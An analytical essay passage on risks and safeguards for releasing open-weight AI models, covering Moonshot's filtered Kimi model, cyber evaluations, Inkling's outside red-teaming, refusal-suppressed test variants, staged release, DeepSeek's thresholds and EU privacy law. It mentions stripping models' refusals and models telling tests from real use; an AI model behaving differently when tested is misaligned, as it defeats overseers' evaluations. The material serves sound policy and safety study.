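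The Chinese company Moonshot provided some evidence of this in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company had reduced the model's hacking abilities and planned to publish its weights. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

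Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts. The version with the removal failed twice as often but still solved 81.0%.

An attacker might make up the difference just by trying more often. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, an 81.0% success rate in three attempts would mean a 42.5% chance each time. Five attempts would then succeed in

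1 − (1 − 0.425)⁵ ≈ 94%

of cases, which is more than the unfiltered version managed in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it would probably take more attempts than this, but trying again costs very little on one's own computer.

The comparison is still valuable because few developers publish results with and without a safeguard, but it would be more informative if it also covered further training. Security exercises are much easier to find than reliable instructions for a biological weapon, and a strong coding model already has most of the skills needed to learn from the exercises. Moonshot's filter therefore probably protects less against fine-tuning than the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which also removed more ability.

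Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still less capable than hosted models that had been public for at least three months. Maier notes that outsiders cannot check this claim because it rests on an internal test. The standard itself is also flawed, because a slightly less capable open model with none of a hosted model's controls could be more useful to a criminal.

### Testing the open models of 2026

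British and American government testing bodies assessed Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, before its weights became public. NIST published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models. A year earlier, without hints, gpt-oss and o3 had failed every task in OpenAI's simulated networks. The networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but it would be unsafe to assume that open models are still as weak in cybersecurity as gpt-oss was.

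Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it scored 32% on an exploit-writing test, ahead of 24% for GLM-5.2, another open model. But on 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best comparison models did so on an average of 20.

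The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. This made little difference with Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. Moonshot published the weights anyway, after a preliminary assessment of limited scope.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, tested its first open models more broadly. It released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. Besides its own evaluations, it had four outside organisations look for problems:

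- Scale AI tested for general misuse;
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users;
- FAR.AI tested for weapons knowledge and hacking ability;
- Apollo Research tested for deception and sabotage.

Thinking Machines Lab also tested modified versions of its model, as OpenAI had. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes variants with their refusals suppressed, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that posed by existing open models. This is again a relative standard, though the company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

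The model card shows why such variants are necessary. On StrongREJECT, a test of how well models resist harmful requests, Inkling scored 98.6%, and the eight other models compared scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. These scores hardly distinguish the models, and they become irrelevant once someone removes the refusals. The card also recommends adding moderation software around the model. This is good advice for a firm with customers, but the software won't constrain an attacker.

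Thinking Machines Lab is more cautious about filtering than *Deep Ignorance* might suggest. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists several open questions, including whether classifiers can find hazardous text at scale without discarding much useful science, and whether they can handle paraphrased or disguised text. The company also wants researchers to use fine-tuning to test whether filtering reduces the real help a model gives. Results from the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* cannot settle that question for a model like Inkling, which has about 140 times as many parameters.

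Thinking Machines Lab gave customers access to its next model through its own service without yet publishing the weights. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), dated 5 November, customers could use and fine-tune the model there while outside safety tests continued, but could not download the weights or their own modified versions. If the testers found something serious, the company could still restrict or withdraw the model. However, it had already announced that it intended to publish the weights the following week, which left little time to investigate an unexpected result or retrain the model.

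## What erasure implies for releasing dangerous models

A developer can no more take back a model that helps people build weapons than one that reveals a woman's epilepsy. The experience with erasure therefore suggests a wider argument about publishing weights:

1. People discover some of a model's harms only after its release.
2. Nobody can recall published weights.
3. Nobody can reliably remove knowledge or abilities from a trained model.
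4. Safeguards against serious harm must therefore be in place before publication.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly advises developers to evaluate the risks before releasing open weights, using the tests they would use for a closed model plus further tests that account for fine-tuning. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats everything a developer does before release as more important because release cannot be undone.

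### How far the premises hold

Good evidence supports the first premise. Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, and researchers reported child abuse images in its training data 14 months later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good test results may not hold there. It proposes explicit triggers for re-evaluating a model when something changes.

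However, the first premise also weakens the conclusion, because nobody can build a safeguard against an unforeseen harm. The premise better supports releasing a model gradually, or leaving a margin of error, than adding more tests.

The second premise is the hardest to dispute. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But motivated users can still find copies, as they did after Runway withdrew its model.

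The third premise is too broad. Full retraining can remove a forum post, and filtering the training data kept hazardous biology out of the small models in *Deep Ignorance*. The premise holds mainly for methods that use less compute to change an existing model, and for general abilities such as hacking.

Even perfect removal would not change copies that people had already downloaded, so the argument for acting early does not depend on the third premise. But the premise limits what a developer can do early. If the developer also cannot reliably remove a dangerous ability before publication, withholding the weights may be its only dependable safeguard.

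The argument also relies on an unstated premise that the possible harm is serious enough to justify delay. This is plausible for a model that could help someone cause an epidemic, but not for a small translation model.

### When one copy is enough

Erasure is worth doing even if it only partly succeeds. Suppose 20 acquaintances would look up the woman's diagnosis and find it. If replacing the weights behind popular chatbots cuts each person's chance of finding it to 10%, two of them will find it on average instead of 20.

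Now suppose 20 groups want to use a model to develop a biological weapon. Hosting sites remove it, which leaves each group with a 10% chance of getting a copy. The chance that at least one group succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A group with a copy would still need materials and laboratory skill, and most groups would probably fail. But the removal has achieved very little, so stopping them would depend almost entirely on those obstacles.

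Under the CNIL's proportionality test, a €3 million training run might be too expensive to justify for a single diagnosis, but it would be trivial next to the cost of an epidemic.

A person who wants her data erased can write to the company, complain to a data protection authority or go to court. The future victims of an attack that uses a released model don't know they will be victims, so they can't ask the developer for anything. The developer or a regulator has to raise the problem without a request from them.

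How long an old copy stays harmful also depends on the kind of harm it can do. The woman's diagnosis will be as private in ten years as it is now, so an old model that reveals it can still harm her. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as developers fix those flaws and better models appear. Dangerous biological knowledge probably stays useful to attackers longer than knowledge of particular software flaws.

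Failed erasure is therefore strong evidence that a developer cannot withdraw dangerous weights after release, but it doesn't show how many people would misuse them or how much the model would help them do so.

### What openness offers

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) makes a detailed case for open weights. Its 25 authors include academics and staff of Meta and Hugging Face, two companies with an interest in open models.

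One benefit of releasing weights is privacy. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and summarise patients' records without sending them to the developer, which it could not do through a provider's website. Keeping the records in the hospital could protect the woman's medical file even if the same weights had memorised her cousin's post.

Releasing weights also helps independent researchers scrutinise models. Staufer's test of personal facts and Cooper and colleagues' test of memorised books both used probabilities that many hosted services hide. Kapoor and colleagues also note that companies regularly retire closed models, so other researchers cannot repeat earlier experiments. They accept that weights alone are not enough for some research, such as tracing a model's biases back to its training data.

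Open weights also help competition. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so few organisations could build their own. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the French developer Mistral presents its open models as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. Kapoor and colleagues add that when many products depend on one model, they may all fail in the same way, and that open models reduce this danger because people can customise them. This benefit is limited because products built on a popular open model such as Llama inherit its flaws.

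Even some companies that sell access to closed models accept much of this. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has never advocated banning open models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Closed weights can be stolen, and a thief could obtain a more capable model than any open one, possibly without the safeguards that a careful publisher would have built in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known theft of weights that had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, but warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The risk of theft is a good reason to protect closed weights and to filter dangerous knowledge out of closed models too, but a weak reason to publish them, because publication gives the model to everyone, whereas a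 government that steals it may keep it secret.

Developers can provide some of the benefits of open release without publishing the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines other ways to pursue the goals of open source. For example, a developer could give outside auditors full access to the weights before release. The auditors could then scrutinize the model fairly well, but this would not help the hospital.

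### Counting only the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that an open model should be judged only by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds beyond that from closed models, search engines and other existing tools. A chatbot that explains a pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia explains it equally well.

Their framework for analysing each kind of misuse has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who might carry it out, the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could meet it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Six of the seven earlier studies they assessed had not completed these steps.

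The framework does not always support open release. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and others can then use the fine-tuned model without any skill. They rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, and as of February 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models for this.

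That second rating looks out of date. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency links the attackers' lower costs largely to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Keeping weights closed therefore does not keep all criminals out, because some get access through resellers, though a provider can cut off any reseller's account it finds.

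The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. Ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. But the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, so a risk assessment also has to consider their cost and scale. Assessors who looked only at whether open models enabled new kinds of attack would have found almost no added risk.

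Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to tools for finding flaws, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. According to Martin, David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, has since warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Kapoor and colleagues' framework can accommodate this, since they ask analysts to state such assumptions and expect the answers to change.

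Small increases in risk can also add up, which was the weakness of OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of this gradual build-up and argues that companies or regulators must first set a tolerable level of risk, then measure each increase against it. Better defences could keep the added risk low even as models improve.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A publisher that used this estimate to argue that its model adds nothing new would be ignoring the controls on hosted models, as Moonshot did in its case for releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. The short gap also limits what one developer can achieve by holding back,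 since another may publish a comparable model within months.

Erasure law gives much less weight to whether information is already available. In *Google Spain* (2014), the CJEU held that a search engine may have to remove links to a page about someone even if the page lawfully stays online. By the same reasoning, the company that scraped the forum could not refuse the woman's request just because the post was still online.

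### Rules in Europe, China and the United States

The EU's AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from two documentation duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk when its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights.

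The Act is less suited to what happens after publication. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to "withdraw or recall" a model. The provider of a hosted model could comply within minutes, but an open-weight developer could do little more than close its download page.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how developers can meet these duties. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign the chapter report their risk assessments and safeguards to the EU's AI Office. These safeguards can include withholding the weights at first and widening access in stages.

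The code applies the idea of added risk to theft. A developer does not have to protect a model that is less capable than one already available for download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The duty to protect any other model ends when the developer publishes its weights.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption makes sense because a licence cannot control a file that anyone can download, which also makes the decision to first publish a model far more important than any later one.

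In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei argued that such a ban would not address his most serious security concerns, including the risk that authoritarian governments build more powerful models for their own use. It would also do little against criminals, who could ignore it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of their models once they publish them.

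### Staged access and delay

In a staged release, a developer gives access to progressively larger groups while it can still withdraw the model. Thinking Machines Lab proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each point. It asks whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem", including the people who would have to defend against misuse, is ready.

A larger group helps to find rare problems. Suppose a harmful failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations. The chance that it occurs at least once in 10,000 test conversations is

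1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

It is almost certain to occur in a million conversations on a hosted service, although someone still has to notice and report it. This stage could be decisive for the woman because the company's testers have never heard of her, but her colleague might type in her name while the company can still retrain the model without leaving old copies behind.

Staged access is less useful for finding out what a skilled attacker could do. Most users of a hosted model cannot train away its refusals, so the developer also has to build the version an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The weights must stay secure during the early stages, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA showed.

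Delaying release can help even if nobody learns anything new about the model. A developer whose model is unusually good at finding software flaws could use it to help defenders fix those flaws, then publish the weights a few months later, when attackers would find fewer unpatched systems. This works less well for biology, because vaccines are harder to deploy than software updates.

Waiting by itself does nothing for erasure. The company has to use the time to collect requests, test for memorised data and retrain.

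### DeepSeek's release thresholds

A threshold sets conditions in advance, before a developer has a finished model that it wants to publish. DeepSeek announced one in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek assigns a level separately for each risk, so a model that is mediocre overall could still face restrictions because of its hacking ability:

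| Level | Compared with other models | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, stricter safeguards and approval by an internal committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's "red lines" |

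DeepSeek tests every model it may publish with its chat service's safeguards removed, because people who download the model will not have them. For L2 models, it prioritizes safeguards that still work after release and considers a staged release, according to Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology outlet. It also records how much risk a release adds and how much it contributes to the accumulated total, which partly answers the objection that small increases in risk can add up unnoticed.

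If a rival releases a stronger open model, a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without any change to its weights. That is reasonable under the added-risk view, but it means the least cautious developer can relax the conditions for everyone who uses such a comparison. The red lines are closer to the fixed limit that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* called for. How well they work depends on where DeepSeek draws them and whether a committee of its own staff would block a commercially important release.

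The policy does little for the woman. DeepSeek's model cards will describe how the company handled personal information in its training data, but leaking that information is not one of the four risks, so under this policy a memorised diagnosis would not delay a model's release.

### Checks the GDPR already requires

The GDPR imposes its own duties before processing begins. They apply to training a model on personal data, and to publishing the model if its weights contain personal data.

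Article 25 requires data protection by design. When a controller decides how to process data, it must choose suitable safeguards, taking account of the available technology, the cost and the risks to people. Removing duplicates and testing for memorisation are cheap enough that a developer would struggle to justify leaving them out. Differential privacy is a harder case, because VaultGemma, which was trained with it, lost so much ability.

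Article 25(2) may be stricter. By default, a controller must not make personal data accessible to "an indefinite number of natural persons" without the individual's intervention. Publishing weights that have memorised the woman's diagnosis seems to do that. The wording is not limited to privacy settings, such as whether strangers can see a new social media profile, though a developer might argue that the rule is meant for them.

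Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out its safeguards. It must also review the assessment when the risks change, as they do when a company publishes the weights of an internal model.

If the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot sufficiently reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the supervisory authority before going ahead. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more for complex cases, so a company that submits a complete request might have to wait 14 weeks. The authority can also ban the processing.

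This procedure improves on DeepSeek's policy because it is a legal duty and an outside body can say no. But the company makes the first assessment itself, and if it wrongly rates the risk as low, it may never contact the authority.

The assessment also covers only risks from processing personal data. A model could pass it and still help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Act covers that danger, but it does not require the AI Office to approve a model before its developer publishes the weights.
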